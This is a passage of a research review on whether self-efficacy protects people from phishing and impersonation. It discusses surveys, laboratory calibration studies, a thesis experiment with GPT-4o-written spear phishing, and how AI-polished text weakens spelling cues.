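Time pressure is one condition under which higher self-efficacy can go with less effort. Beck and Schmidt had students answer 42 maths problems in six blocks of seven and rate their self-efficacy before each block. Half the students had unlimited time and half had seven minutes a block. With unlimited time, a ten-point rise in a student's self-efficacy (on a 100-point scale) went with about 12 more seconds on each problem, but under the time limit it went with about 5 fewer.

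Extra time helped a great deal up to about 30 seconds a problem and very little after that, so speeding up was a good choice for students who were lingering but hurt those who were already quick. Beck and Schmidt estimate that a student under time pressure who went from moderate to high self-efficacy would cut her time from 43 to 29 seconds a problem, and her score would drop from about 64% to 59%. The score estimate combines the relationship between self-efficacy and time with the one between time and scores. Self-efficacy had no significant direct effect on scores, so its effect on time is much better established than its effect on results.

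The effect of self-efficacy on effort also depends on whether a person has already decided to attempt the task. Beck and Schmidt describe a 2008 experiment by Vancouver, More and Yoder in which players clicked on squares moving around a screen and chose beforehand how long to spend on each, up to ten seconds. Players were less sure of hitting smaller squares and skipped them more often, but when they did try, they gave them more time than the large ones. Higher self-efficacy made players more likely to attempt a square but led them to spend less time on it once they did.

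The two sides come closest to agreeing about preparation, since Bandura himself thought some doubt useful at that stage. *Preparatory Efficacy Effects on Practice Effort and Performance* reports two golf experiments in which participants could divide 30 practice putts among three targets as they chose. They practised least on the target they were most confident about. That is sensible when the confidence is justified, so the result shows how people allocate effort but doesn't establish that anyone became complacent.

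Experiments on overconfidence test for complacency more directly. Stone (1994), in *Overconfidence in initial self-efficacy judgments*, led participants in a complex decision task to expect to do well. They became overconfident about their choices but put in no more effort and performed no better. Participants led to expect slightly poor results worked harder and did better. Moores and Chang (2009) followed 108 students on a systems analysis course and found that self-efficacy was associated with better performance overall, but with worse later performance among overconfident students. They measured overconfidence as expected minus actual performance, which makes weak students more likely to count as overconfident, so some of the negative result may reflect weak students continuing to do badly.

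The negative effect can also appear between people. *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance (2014)* describes an experiment in which higher self-efficacy lowered people's motivation and the quality of their work, though they completed more tasks. An employee who clears her inbox faster but reads each message less carefully would fit this pattern.

### What complacency would look like in an inbox

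Reading email resembles the conditions that produced negative effects. Employees are short of time, so an extra minute on one message leaves less for other work, and they rarely learn whether they judged a message correctly. A project funded by the US National Science Foundation and listed on Grantome is based on the hypothesis that these two conditions together make self-efficacy harmful. Under this hypothesis, people who can't see how well they are doing rely on how good they think they are, and they stop too soon if other work is waiting. The listing describes a prediction and is not about email, though the prediction fits email closely.

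These experiments only partly resemble detecting phishing or impersonation at work. Mastermind players knew that every game contained a puzzle, whereas an employee has to suspect a deception before her effort to detect it can rise or fall. None of the experiments included an opponent who was trying to seem ordinary, or tracked people's vigilance over months of routine work.

Complacency would change how carefully a person reads messages before it changed how often she fell for phishing. In the weeks when she felt most confident, she would spend less time on each message and check sender addresses and links less often. Her sensitivity (d′) would fall because she was gathering less evidence, whereas a relaxed criterion alone would leave it unchanged. To detect this, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly, include genuine messages, and record how long they spent on each one.

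The harm from reduced effort depends on the fake. Beck and Schmidt's students gained from extra time only up to a point, and a reader facing a message with no visible flaws may gain nothing from a second minute of reading. Reading less carefully would then do little additional harm, whereas not calling the supposed sender would be a serious mistake.

The moving-squares experiment suggests that the two kinds of self-efficacy could have opposite effects here. Higher self-efficacy made people more willing to start a task, and ringing back is mostly a decision to start. It also made them spend less effort once they had started, and scrutinising a message depends on that effort. A questionnaire that added the two beliefs into a single score could show no relationship with behaviour even if both had strong effects.

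## Surveys of self-efficacy and security behaviour

Most of the evidence linking self-efficacy to computer security comes from questionnaires that ask people how capable they feel and how safely they behave or intend to behave. Researchers then look at how the answers correlate. *A systematic literature review of how cybersecurity-related behavior has been assessed* covered 26 articles and found that self-assessment was the most common way of measuring behaviour. People who feel capable tend to report safer habits. The usefulness of this finding to an employer concerned about phishing depends on what the questions measure, and phishing surveys often measure something other than self-efficacy as Bandura meant it.

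### Protection motivation theory

Self-efficacy entered security research largely through protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 to explain how people respond to health warnings. He added self-efficacy, a concept he took from Bandura, in a 1983 revision. In the revised theory, people assess a danger in two ways. Threat appraisal covers how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely they are to suffer it (vulnerability). Coping appraisal covers whether the recommended precaution works (response efficacy), whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy), and how much time, effort or embarrassment it involves (response cost). People who see a serious threat and a precaution they can manage become motivated to protect themselves. Response efficacy is close to what Bandura called an outcome expectation.

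An accounts clerk gets a call from someone who says he is her director and demands a transfer. Her threat appraisal is her sense of how much the firm could lose and how likely it is that a caller would impersonate the director. Her coping appraisal includes her belief that calling the director's usual number would expose an impostor, her belief that she could bring herself to do it, and her dread of annoying him. Security researchers measure each of these with a few questionnaire items and test which ones predict whether people intend to take the precaution.

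The theory fits known dangers better than disguised ones. A questionnaire about phishing brings the threat to mind, but a convincing message at work gives people no reason to think of a threat, so they may never consider whether they can cope with one.

### What the meta-analyses find

A meta-analysis of 92 published information security studies tested protection motivation theory's five predictors of intention. It supported severity, response efficacy and self-efficacy, but found mixed support for vulnerability and none for response cost. An earlier meta-analysis of 71 studies, presented at a conference in 2017, found that two coping beliefs, response efficacy and self-efficacy, had the largest average effects on security behaviour. *Thwarting Instant Messaging Phishing Attacks* (Lee, Gan and Liew, 2023) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hameed and Arachchilage that identified self-efficacy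 as a key predictor in information security.

These results are good evidence that survey answers about self-efficacy and security are correlated across a wide range of precautions. They are weaker evidence about phishing, since the pooled precautions include tasks such as installing software or following a password policy, where people know what to do and can see whether they have done it. People who believe they can install an antivirus program are probably right, but those who believe they can spot a well-written fake may not be.

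Sommestad, Karlzén and Hallberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Studies on Protection Motivation Theory and Information Security Behaviour*, used data from 28 surveys to examine where the theory works best. Correlations were on average 0.05 higher for specific behaviours than for general ones, as Bandura would expect, and 0.03 higher for voluntary behaviour than for mandatory behaviour. Correlations with threat appraisal were 0.08 higher when the threat was to the respondent rather than to their organisation or someone else. All three differences are small, but the last two suggest that the theory fits workplace phishing less well, because the employer usually requires the precaution and stands to lose the money.

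Pooling studies has not settled their disagreements. *Examining the differential effectiveness of fear appeals in information security management* (2023) draws on 341 articles and starts from the premise that research on protection motivation is fragmented and sometimes conflicting. A meta-analysis can average out chance differences between surveys, but if the surveys all rely on self-reports, so does the average.

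### Three surveys about phishing and online fraud

Lee and colleagues surveyed 328 users of messaging apps in Malaysia, recruited through social media, four fifths of them students. They expected people with higher self-efficacy to be at lower risk from phishing but found the reverse. After controlling for attitudes to sharing personal information online, an increase of one standard deviation in self-efficacy was associated with an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation in phishing susceptibility (standardised coefficient 0.191). They suggest that confident people are overconfident and process messages too quickly.

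The susceptibility items in Lee and colleagues' survey asked people how likely they thought they were to become victims, so the result doesn't show that self-efficacy makes people easier to deceive. People with higher self-efficacy rated their own risk slightly higher, whereas overconfident people would presumably rate it lower. In protection motivation theory, feeling vulnerable also helps motivate people to protect themselves, so a higher score could be a good sign. The relationship was weak: self-efficacy and attitude together accounted for 4.6% of the variation in perceived risk, and in the meta-analysis of 71 studies, the correlation between self-efficacy and perceived vulnerability was not significant. Lee and colleagues recommend training that continues to increase self-efficacy, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought it made people easier to deceive.

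Smeou, Perifanou and Economides (2025), in *Factors Affecting Internet Users' Effectiveness to Detect Phishing*, came closer to measuring behaviour by asking people how they would respond to two fakes. In June 2023, 252 people, more than half under 25, answered a questionnaire and then looked at the fakes. One was a copy of a bank's website with two letters swapped in its address and no padlock, and 44.9% said they would enter their codes. The other was an email from the "Paypa1 Team" with a generic greeting and language errors, and 13.3% said they would click the link.

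Self-efficacy for detecting phishing correlated 0.403 with resisting the two fakes in the test. It accounted for about 16% of the variation, a respectable result for a survey. Because the test included no genuine items, someone who distrusts everything would get a perfect score, so the correlation may partly reflect wariness rather than skill.

When Smeou and colleagues put self-efficacy into a model with five other predictors, its coefficient fell to 0.105 and was no longer significant (p = 0.684). This is weak evidence against self-efficacy, because their "information evaluation skills" scale includes the item "I can assess whether an email is spam, advertising, phishing or a scam", which measures detection self-efficacy. When two scales in a model measure nearly the same belief, the model has difficulty separating their effects, and either scale can appear to have none.

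The model's figures are also inconsistent. A coefficient of 0.105 with the reported standard error of 0.072 would normally give a p-value of about 0.15, not 0.684. Another predictor's coefficient of 0.006, with a standard error of 0.149, is far from significant, yet its reported p-value is below 0.001. Smeou and colleagues also describe chi-square tests, so the p-values may come from a different analysis, and the simple correlation is safer to rely on.

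In *Confident yet Concerned*, Adama, Biddle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 236 final-year computing students in Auckland about online fraud in general. Clustering the students by their answers about their attitudes produced two groups of almost equal size. One group felt prepared and confident, while the other felt less prepared and much less confident but was keener to learn.

| Measure | Less confident group | Confident group |
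|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy (10 to 70) | 39.4 | 47.7 |
| Knowledge quiz (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.50 |
| Security intentions (16 to 80) | 54.0 | 55.2 |

The groups differed a great deal in self-efficacy, slightly in knowledge, and not significantly in what they intended to do or in whether they had fallen victim to an attack. Many students also judged messages and websites by cues that are no longer reliable, such as a professional look. In this sample, students with high self-efficacy tended to feel safe and to be less interested in learning.

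Adama and colleagues conclude that self-efficacy may play a foundational role in explaining the two groups. Each extra point on the self-efficacy scale multiplied the odds of belonging to the confident group by 1.08, so the gap of about eight points between the groups' averages corresponds to nearly double the odds. But the program had sorted the students partly by how confident they said they were. We learn little about security from finding that people who say they can handle security problems also say they feel confident about online fraud.

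### Why the studies point both ways

Desolda, Greco and colleagues (2025), in *MORPHEUS*, reviewed research on 50 human factors that affect vulnerability to cyberattacks, including self-efficacy. They cite six studies in which self-efficacy lowered susceptibility to phishing and three in which it encouraged people to report phishing. They also cite two studies in which people with high self-efficacy were more likely to fall for phishing by email or text message. They argue that too much self-efficacy can turn into overconfidence, which makes people less vigilant.

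The balance looks much the same in security research generally. *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour* (2024) lists 14 studies that link self-efficacy to more secure behaviour, against a minority that don't. But such counts weight all studies equally, whether they measured clicks, intentions or, as in the Malaysian survey, respondents' guesses about their own risk. A study in which self-efficacy raises perceived risk and one in which it raises clicks would both count as evidence that self-efficacy increases susceptibility, but they would have quite different implications for training.

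The overconfidence explanation is plausible, but a survey can test it only if it measures accuracy as well as belief. Otherwise, researchers can't distinguish justified confidence from overconfidence, and "too much self-efficacy" means little more than self-efficacy in someone who was deceived. The studies may also disagree because they measured different beliefs.

### Bandura's rules for measuring self-efficacy

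In his *Guide for Constructing Self-Efficacy Scales* (2006), Bandura advises asking people what they can do, not what they will do, because "will" expresses an intention. A clerk may be sure that she could ring her director back and have no intention of doing so. Answers should also describe what people can do now, not what they hope to be able to do after practice.

The questions should include obstacles of increasing difficulty, since almost everyone feels capable of an action when nothing stands in the way. In Bandura's scale for exercise, for example, people rate how sure they are that they can keep to a routine when they are tired, under pressure from work or facing bad weather. He recommends finding the obstacles by interviewing people who have to deal with them. If many people give the highest rating to an item in a trial run, it is too easy and needs a harder obstacle.

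Bandura recommended that people rate each item from 0 (cannot do at all) through 50 (moderately certain they can do it) to 100 (highly certain they can do it), usually in steps of ten. He thought scales with only a few steps were less sensitive, partly because people avoid the extreme answers, which may leave only three points of a five-point scale in use. He also advised letting people answer in private and giving the questionnaire a neutral title, so that they feel less pressure to look capable.

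Finally, Bandura rejected the idea of a single all-purpose scale. General questions leave people to guess which tasks and circumstances the researcher has in mind, and they may bear little relation to the action being studied. Researchers first have to work out what the outcome depends on. Weight, for example, depends on what people buy, how they eat and how much they exercise, so a scale that covers only eating will predict it less well than one that covers all three. Bandura warned that a scale cannot predict an outcome if it targets factors that have little or no effect on it.

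When phishing messages are flawless fakes, the outcome depends mostly on whether people check that a message is genuine, so a scale measuring confidence in detecting fakes could fail to predict anything. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that self-efficacy doesn't matter because they had asked about the wrong action.

### How the security scales compare

The three surveys used the same term for quite different beliefs.

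| Survey | Typical item | Belief it captures | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | "I could successfully gain anti-phishing knowledge if…" | That one can learn about phishing | 1 to 5 |
| Smeou and colleagues | "I know how to detect phishing attempts" | That one can detect phishing | 1 to 7 |
| Adama and colleagues | "I can usually handle whatever cybersecurity challenge comes my way" | That one copes with security problems of any kind | 1 to 7 |

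Lee and colleagues took their six items from an earlier study and dropped one because it conflicted so strongly with the others. The items attach conditions to the task, as Bandura advised, but the task is learning about phishing. Someone may be sure that she could learn about phishing because she knows she hasn't yet, and she could reasonably rate her present risk as high. That alone might produce the positive coefficient.

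The seven items that Smeou and colleagues used measure different things. Three fit detection self-efficacy fairly well: knowing how to detect phishing attempts, being confident of spotting them, and having the technical skills to do so. A fourth is about how well people know how to protect themselves, which could include checking as well as detecting. "I can learn how to spot phishing attempts easily" is about future learning and had the highest average, 4.70 out of 7. "I monitor developments for phishing attempts" describes a habit. "I know many different methods to detect phishing attempts" describes knowledge and had the lowest average, 3.44. None of the items includes an obstacle, so a person thinking of a clumsy lottery email and a person thinking of a perfect copy of her bank's website could give the same answer to any of them.

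Adama and colleagues adapted a ten-item scale of general self-efficacy by adding cybersecurity to each item. Some items mention unforeseen situations or difficult problems, but none describes a particular one. The items are close to the all-purpose measure that Bandura warned against. A computing student might well have thought of removing a virus or recovering an account, which has little to do with refusing a plausible request.

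None of the three scales measures verification self-efficacy. Smeou and colleagues came nearest in another part of their questionnaire, where they asked how important various protections are. Going straight to the official website instead of following a link got the highest average rating, 5.73 out of 7. This rating reflects an outcome expectation, the belief that checking works. Smeou and colleagues did not ask whether respondents could do it when a message said their account would close within the hour.

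Other researchers have also lacked good scales. Chen and colleagues (2024), who tested discussion and role-playing as anti-phishing training, found no validated anti-phishing scale and measured self-efficacy with seven items. In *Self-Efficacy and Security Behavior*, Borgert, Jansen and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed how security researchers study self-efficacy. They found that researchers had treated 276 different variables as its causes or effects, and that definitions and methods varied so much that they could hinder attempts to combine the results. *SoK*, a review of research from 2010 to 2025, reports that researchers keep adding new scales instead of reusing and validating existing ones, so it is often unclear what a given scale measures. This also weakens the meta-analyses, because the scores they pool under one label may measure different things.

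### A worked scale for checking a manager's voice

A company that wants to measure how confident its staff are that they can refuse an urgent request in a manager's voice until they have checked it could begin its questionnaire like this: "Someone who sounds like your manager rings and asks you to make a payment. Rate how certain you are, as of now, that you can hold off until you have reached your manager on the number in the staff directory." People rate their certainty from 0 to 100 for each of the six situations below. The ratings shown are invented, for the clerk and a colleague.

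| Situation | Clerk | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The caller says there is no hurry | 100 | 80 |
| 2. The caller says the payment must go out within the hour | 90 | 70 |
| 3. The caller mentions details that only your manager should know | 70 | 60 |
| 4. The caller gets angry and says you are holding up a deal | 40 | 60 |
| 5. Nobody answers the directory number, and the caller rings again | 30 | 50 |
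| 6. Your last ten checks all confirmed real requests, and your manager complained about the latest | 20 | 30 |
| Average | 58 | 58 |

The averages are identical, and both people would probably tick "agree" if asked whether they can verify suspicious requests, but their ratings describe different problems. The clerk is very sure of herself until the caller gets angry, when her certainty drops from 70 to 40. She might benefit from rehearsing with an actor who shouts. Her colleague is less sure at the start but loses less confidence under pressure. If a rating of at least 50 counts as feeling able to do something, the clerk feels able to check in three of the situations and her colleague in five.

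The wording doesn't mention a fake, because "Could you refuse a fraudster?" would reveal that the caller is a fraudster, which the person taking the call doesn't know. It also leaves out whether the voice sounds odd, since a good clone may not, so a person can score highly without thinking she is good at spotting clones.

The sixth situation is the most relevant to continued rejection, and also the hardest to interpret. The clerk may rate it at 20 because she couldn't face her manager's annoyance again or because she has decided that checking is pointless. Two additional questions, scored separately, would help distinguish these reasons. One would ask how likely ringing the directory number is to expose an impostor, and the other would ask how her manager would react. A third question could measure her intention by asking whether she will check next time.

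The scale would still need testing, because its order of difficulty is a guess. Interviews with people who handle payments might reveal harder obstacles, such as a manager who really does forbid calls during meetings. The best test would be to stage calls that match the six situations and see whether each person checks in the situations where she said she could. Bandura compared ratings with behaviour task by task in his studies of snake phobia, and this was much of the reason his ratings were convincing. The company could also vary the quality of the clone, because verification self-efficacy should predict checking about equally well for poor and excellent clones.

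### What answers given on one occasion cannot show

Even with a better scale, measuring beliefs and behaviour in the same questionnaire would cause problems, because some people describe themselves favourably whatever the question. Suppose the true correlation between self-efficacy and safe behaviour is only 0.10, and a quarter of the variation in each set of answers comes from this tendency. The correlation between the answers would then be 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25, or about 0.33, with more than two thirds of it due to the tendency to answer favourably.

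Researchers often test for this problem, but the tests can miss it. Lee and colleagues checked how well each of their measures could be predicted from the others, treating a statistic above 3.3 as a sign of the problem. Their highest value was 1.087. A value of 3.3 means that the other measures account for about 70% of the variation in one of them. The inflated correlation in the example would give only about 1.12, so passing the test rules out only very severe distortion.

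The direction of influence is equally hard to establish. Researchers chose the direction in these surveys' models, from self-efficacy to behaviour or risk, but past refusals may just as well have raised self-efficacy.

People also can't report failures they never noticed. Among the computing students, 21% said they had fallen victim to a scam or fraud and another 16% weren't sure. If AI made phishing more successful and harder to notice, people's self-reported behaviour and self-efficacy might not change.

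For the same reason, repeating the questionnaire six months later would show whether people's self-efficacy had lasted, but not whether their refusals had.

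## Laboratory tests of confidence against accuracy

In laboratory studies, unlike in most surveys, researchers can tell justified confidence from overconfidence because they know which emails are fake. Participants judge whether each email is real or fake and say how sure they are. In some studies they also rate their self-efficacy, nearly always for detection.

### How closely belief follows accuracy

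Wang, Li and Rao (2016), in *Overconfidence in Phishing Email Detection*, tested 600 people from 47 US states, with an average age of 52. Participants first rated how strongly they agreed that they could recognise phishing emails and tell them from legitimate ones. Each then judged 16 emails drawn at random from a pool of 50. Half the pool was real phishing aimed at bank customers, and the rest was real mail from banks and other financial companies. After each judgement, participants rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

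The 600 participants were right 67% of the time. Accuracy correlated .27 with a person's average confidence and .16 with self-efficacy. Kleitman and colleagues cite the result as showing that confidence predicts accuracy even after controlling for self-efficacy, while the study's own abstract stresses how poorly such beliefs predict it. The figures support both readings. With a sample this large, the correlations are clearly not due to chance, but confidence accounts for only 7.1% of the variation in accuracy and self-efficacy for only 2.5%. A person whose average confidence was 12 points above someone else's would be only about 4 points more accurate.

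A test of 16 emails also understates how well confidence and self-efficacy predict accuracy. At 67% accuracy, luck alone would give people's scores a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the actual standard deviation was 15. Correcting roughly for this would raise accuracy's correlation with confidence to about .43 and with self-efficacy to about .26, both still far below the correlations above .8 in Bandura's snake experiment.

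Kleitman and colleagues found a similar correlation among 150 psychology students in Sydney, who each sorted 40 emails. Before the task, the students rated how far they agreed that they could detect phishing emails. These ratings correlated .16 with accuracy on the fakes and had no significant correlation with accuracy on genuine mail. Confidence during the task had slightly stronger correlations with accuracy, at .24 for fakes and .23 for genuine mail. The students had also written a definition of phishing, and its quality correlated .32 with accuracy on fakes. Self-rated competence added nothing to the statistical model's predictions once the model included definition quality, verbal reasoning and confidence during the task.

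Participants rated themselves before seeing any of the emails, so these weak correlations fit Bandura's view that people judge their ability poorly when they don't know what a task demands.

### What makes people overconfident

Wang and colleagues' participants were 81% confident on average, 14 percentage points above their accuracy, and four in five were overconfident to some degree. The researchers tested which factors were associated with accuracy, confidence, and the gap between them. The table converts their main results into percentage points. Each row shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a factor, holding the other factors constant.

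| Factor | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the emails | +3.6 | +1.4 |
| Unevenness of that time from email to email | −3.6 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Familiarity with the companies named | +0.7 (not significant) | +3.5 |
| General optimism | −0.6 (not significant) | +1.8 |
| Easiness of the emails | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| Self-efficacy for detecting phishing | +2.2 | +2.5 |

Of these factors, familiarity is the most worrying for impersonation, because an impostor chooses a name that the target knows. People who knew the companies were more confident in their judgements but no more accurate. People who took longer judged better and were less overconfident, although this may be because people who care about getting the answers right take longer. Past victims of identity theft were not significantly more accurate than anyone else, so they had apparently learned little about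 judging emails from the experience.

People with higher self-efficacy were both more accurate and more confident, by about the same amount, so self-efficacy barely affected overconfidence. Wang and colleagues had expected otherwise, partly because of Vancouver's Mastermind experiments. People with higher self-efficacy also didn't hurry. The correlation between self-efficacy and time spent was .03. This counts against the idea that confident people are generally careless readers, but it can't show whether the same person reads less carefully when she feels surest.

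How overconfident people look also depends on how researchers ask. At the end of the task, Wang and colleagues' participants estimated how many emails they had judged correctly. Their average estimate, 68%, was almost exactly right, but individual estimates correlated only .14 with actual scores. The average was accurate because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

The rating scale also affects how confident people appear. Wang and colleagues used a scale that started at 50%, so someone with no idea of the answer couldn't rate their confidence any lower, which raises the average. Kleitman and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100% and found average confidence of 74% and average accuracy of 76%, so their students were not overconfident overall. They also counted seeking more information as a correct response to any email, which increased the students' accuracy scores.

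In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.2 to write workplace emails for an invented energy company, then revised them by hand. The emails came in pairs on the same subject, one genuine and one fake. Thirty people learned nine common signs of phishing, took a short quiz and then judged the whole set. The analysis covers 146 emails. Participants were right 82% of the time, and their average confidence, again on a scale from 0 to 100, works out to about 78.

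Those overall averages understate people's overconfidence about phishing emails. Winokur and colleagues' participants judged 89% of the genuine emails correctly but only 75% of the fakes, and they were about equally confident on both. People tend to call emails genuine, so they are right more often about the ones that are. *Research shows people are overconfident about identifying phishing emails*, a Missouri S&T news release on later work by Canfield, reports that when people were 90% to 99% confident, they identified only about 56% of the phishing emails correctly.

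### Whether doubt comes at the right moment

Someone who judges email poorly could still protect herself if she felt less sure when she was wrong, because the doubt would prompt her to check. Psychologists call this ability resolution. A person who is always 70% sure and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because she is equally sure when she is right and when she is wrong. Li, Wang and Rao (2016), in *An Examination of the Calibration and Resolution Skills in Phishing Email Detection*, found that calibration and resolution are distinct skills affected by different factors.

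In Winokur and colleagues' data, average confidence was 80.1% for right answers and 70.3% for wrong ones. After allowing for differences between people and between emails, the gap was about 9 points. The gap is highly statistically significant but doesn't help much in practice, because the ratings varied by more than 20 points either way. If the ratings followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence were unrelated to accuracy.

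In two experiments, Canfield et al. found that more confident people were better at telling fake emails from genuine ones, but also more willing to treat any email as legitimate. Both results held whether or not participants knew what share of the emails was fake, and whichever task they did first. The two tendencies have opposite effects on whether someone catches a fake, so a manager can't tell from confidence alone whether an employee is skilled or trusting.

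Canfield et al. also show how much people's actions can differ from their judgements. According to the engineering magazine Design World, participants identified just over half of the phishing emails but left three quarters of the phishing links unclicked, so they must have left roughly a fifth of the fakes alone without recognising them. A study that scores what people do with a message therefore partly measures caution.

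Students in Kleitman and colleagues' study could act on doubt by choosing to seek more information, but they did so for only about 8% of fakes and 7% of genuine emails. Those who rated their own competence higher chose this option slightly more often (a correlation of .20), although complacent people would be expected to choose it less. Students who gave better definitions of phishing also chose it more, so knowledge may explain both the higher self-ratings and the information seeking. When the researchers asked students what they would do, 35% of the answers described safe methods, such as asking the IT department or contacting a known sender outside the email. Another 17% described potentially dangerous ones, such as replying or clicking the link.

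### A worked example: more suspicion, then better fakes

Suppose an employee judging a set of test emails catches 80% of the phishing messages and wrongly flags 20% of the genuine ones. Her d′, which measures how well she separates the two, is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. After a course, she catches 90% of the phishing messages but flags about 34% of the genuine ones. Her d′ is still 1.28 + 0.40 = 1.68, while her criterion, c, has moved from 0 to −0.44, so she is more suspicious but no better at telling phishing from genuine mail.

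The trainee's overall accuracy has fallen from 80% to about 78%, but an employer who recorded only her responses to fakes would see her failure rate drop from 20% to 10% and might credit the course with teaching her to spot phishing. If 10 in every 1,000 messages she receives outside the test were phishing, the course would help her catch one more fake and lead her to distrust about 140 more genuine emails. That trade-off may still be worth it where one mistake is very expensive, which is consistent with Canfield and Fischhoff's argument for targeting response bias.

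Suppose instead that she takes no course and the fakes improve. Her d′ falls to 1.0 and her criterion is neutral, at c = 0. She catches about 69% of the fakes and flags about 31% of the genuine mail, so she is right about 69% of the time. If she was 80% confident before, her confidence matched her accuracy exactly, but the same confidence now makes her overconfident by 11 points.

| Situation | Fakes caught | Genuine mail flagged | Correct overall | d′ | c | Overconfidence at 80% confidence |
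|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 | 0 points |
| After the course | 90% | 34% | 78% | 1.68 | −0.44 | 2 points |
| With better fakes instead | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1.0 | 0 | 11 points |

Her confidence would probably drop a little in reality. In Wang and colleagues' results, as emails got harder, accuracy fell about three points for every point that confidence fell. If that ratio held here, her confidence would fall to about 77%, and she would be overconfident by about 8 points. This extrapolates from emails collected by 2013, which varied much less in difficulty than crude and AI-written phishing do.

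### A direct test with AI-written spear phishing

Six students at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested whether self-efficacy matters differently when AI writes the phishing message. *The effect of different spear phishing e-mails on consumer vulnerability* is a master's thesis based on their experiment. They recruited 156 people through social media, mostly students and young adults, with an average age of 25. Participants handled email for Sam de Jong, a fictional 25-year-old marketer at the online shop Bol.com, and each saw seven genuine emails and seven spear phishing emails. GPT-4o had written the phishing emails from Sam's profile for about half the participants, and the student researchers had written them by hand for the rest.

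At the start, the students told participants only that they were studying how people organise their mailboxes, so participants had no warning to look for phishing. Participants chose what they would do with each email. Replying to a fake, clicking a link in it or downloading an attachment counted as falling for it, while investigating, reporting, deleting or ignoring it counted as handling it correctly. Participants then rated their self-efficacy from 1 to 7 on three statements, such as "It is easy for me to identify an email as spear phishing", and averaged 4.9.

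Participants handled 69% of the AI-written fakes correctly and 73% of the human-written ones. After adjustment for the other factors, the gap was 6.7 percentage points (95% CI 0 to 13.3, p = .050). The thesis treats this as not significant, though a result this close to the threshold is weak evidence either way.

The interaction tested whether the gap between AI-written and human-written fakes changes as self-efficacy rises. The gap widened by about 1.6 percentage points for each extra point of self-efficacy, so the advantage of high self-efficacy was slightly smaller against AI. This would be expected if detection self-efficacy helps only while fakes contain usable cues. But the p-value was .55, and the confidence interval ran from a gap 7.0 points wider to one 3.8 points narrower. Over two points of the scale, that interval is compatible with either a serious disadvantage for confident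 people facing AI or a useful protection.

The experiment was too small to tell these apart. Given this uncertainty, it had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if each point of self-efficacy changed the accuracy gap between AI and human writing by about 7.6 percentage points, which is more than the whole gap. The test also included only seven fakes. At an average score of 71%, luck alone would account for about two thirds of the variation between people, leaving little for any belief to predict. And because there was only one set of seven fakes from each source, a difference between the groups could reflect those particular emails rather than AI writing in general.

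Another weakness is that the thesis measured self-efficacy after participants had sorted 14 emails, so their ratings may reflect how hard the task felt. The type of phishing email could also have changed the ratings, for example if the polished AI emails raised no doubts and left people feeling capable. A rating from before the task would have avoided this. The thesis also scored only the phishing emails, although participants responded to genuine ones too, so the results can't separate skill at telling the two apart from a general tendency to suspect emails.

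Cue knowledge was the only factor that clearly predicted safer responses. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with 5.3 percentage points more fakes handled correctly (p = .014). The thesis concludes that training should teach people to recognise the signs of phishing as well as build their confidence. However, the scale measured how much attention people said they pay to various signs, not whether they know them. It also asked only about emails they already find suspicious. Five of the eight items were dropped for statistical reasons, and the remaining three appear to cover the sender's address and errors in spelling and grammar. AI removes those errors. The thesis raises the question of whether cue knowledge protects people equally well against AI-written messages, but does not test it.

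The same design would need about 3,400 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as small as the one in the thesis. A longer test with more fakes from each source would need fewer participants, and the genuine emails could also be scored without extra testing.

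## AI-written phishing and the loss of written warning signs

Most anti-phishing training teaches people to look for cues, features of a message that help them judge whether it is genuine. Jacobs and Sharp (2023) examined real phishing emails collected by three US colleges for errors such as bad spelling, technical signs such as a faked domain, and visual signs such as an out-of-date logo. Teaching a list like this assumes that future phishing will look like past phishing. Bad spelling was a useful cue for years only because many attackers wrote badly, and a language model lets any of them write well. People who learned the old cues may still believe they can spot phishing after the cues have stopped working.

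### The value of a spelling mistake

Cue validity is how much a cue changes the odds that a message is fake. Its measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of phishing emails that have the cue divided by the share of genuine emails that have it. Multiplying the odds before seeing the cue by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose that 60% of phishing emails and 5% of genuine ones contain spelling errors, making errors 12 times as common in phishing. If a reader thinks an email is as likely to be phishing as not, an error raises the odds of phishing from 1 to 1 to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. Error-free text appears in 40% of phishing emails and 95% of genuine ones, a ratio of 0.42, so it is mildly reassuring and lowers the probability from 50% to about 30%.

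Now suppose that attackers use a language model and errors appear in only 5% of phishing emails, the same rate as in legitimate ones. Both ratios are 1, so the probability that an email is phishing stays at 50% whether or not it has errors. A reader who still follows the old rule wrongly lowers her estimate to 30% when the text is clean.

The table adds two cases in between, again with invented numbers.

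| Situation | Errors in phishing | Errors in genuine mail | Chance of phishing if there are errors | Chance of phishing if the text is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write all phishing | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| AI writes half of it | 32.5% | 5% | 87% | 42% |
| AI writes all of it | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| AI also polishes genuine mail | 5% | 1% | 83% | 49% |

Courses that tell people to distrust bad spelling still give sound advice, because errors remain a good reason for suspicion. The harm comes when readers infer that a well-written message is probably safe, since clean text is no longer a good reason to trust a message. Few courses teach this inference, but readers can easily draw it themselves.

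A reader who relies on this one cue to sort a test that is half phishing might at first catch 60% of the fakes and flag 5% of the genuine mail, for a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9. She is right about 78% of the time and, if she follows the probabilities above, about 78% confident on average. Once AI writes all the phishing, she catches 5% of the fakes, her d′ is 0 and she is right half the time. Her average confidence is still about 71%, so she is now overconfident by 21 points, though she judges messages the same way as before.

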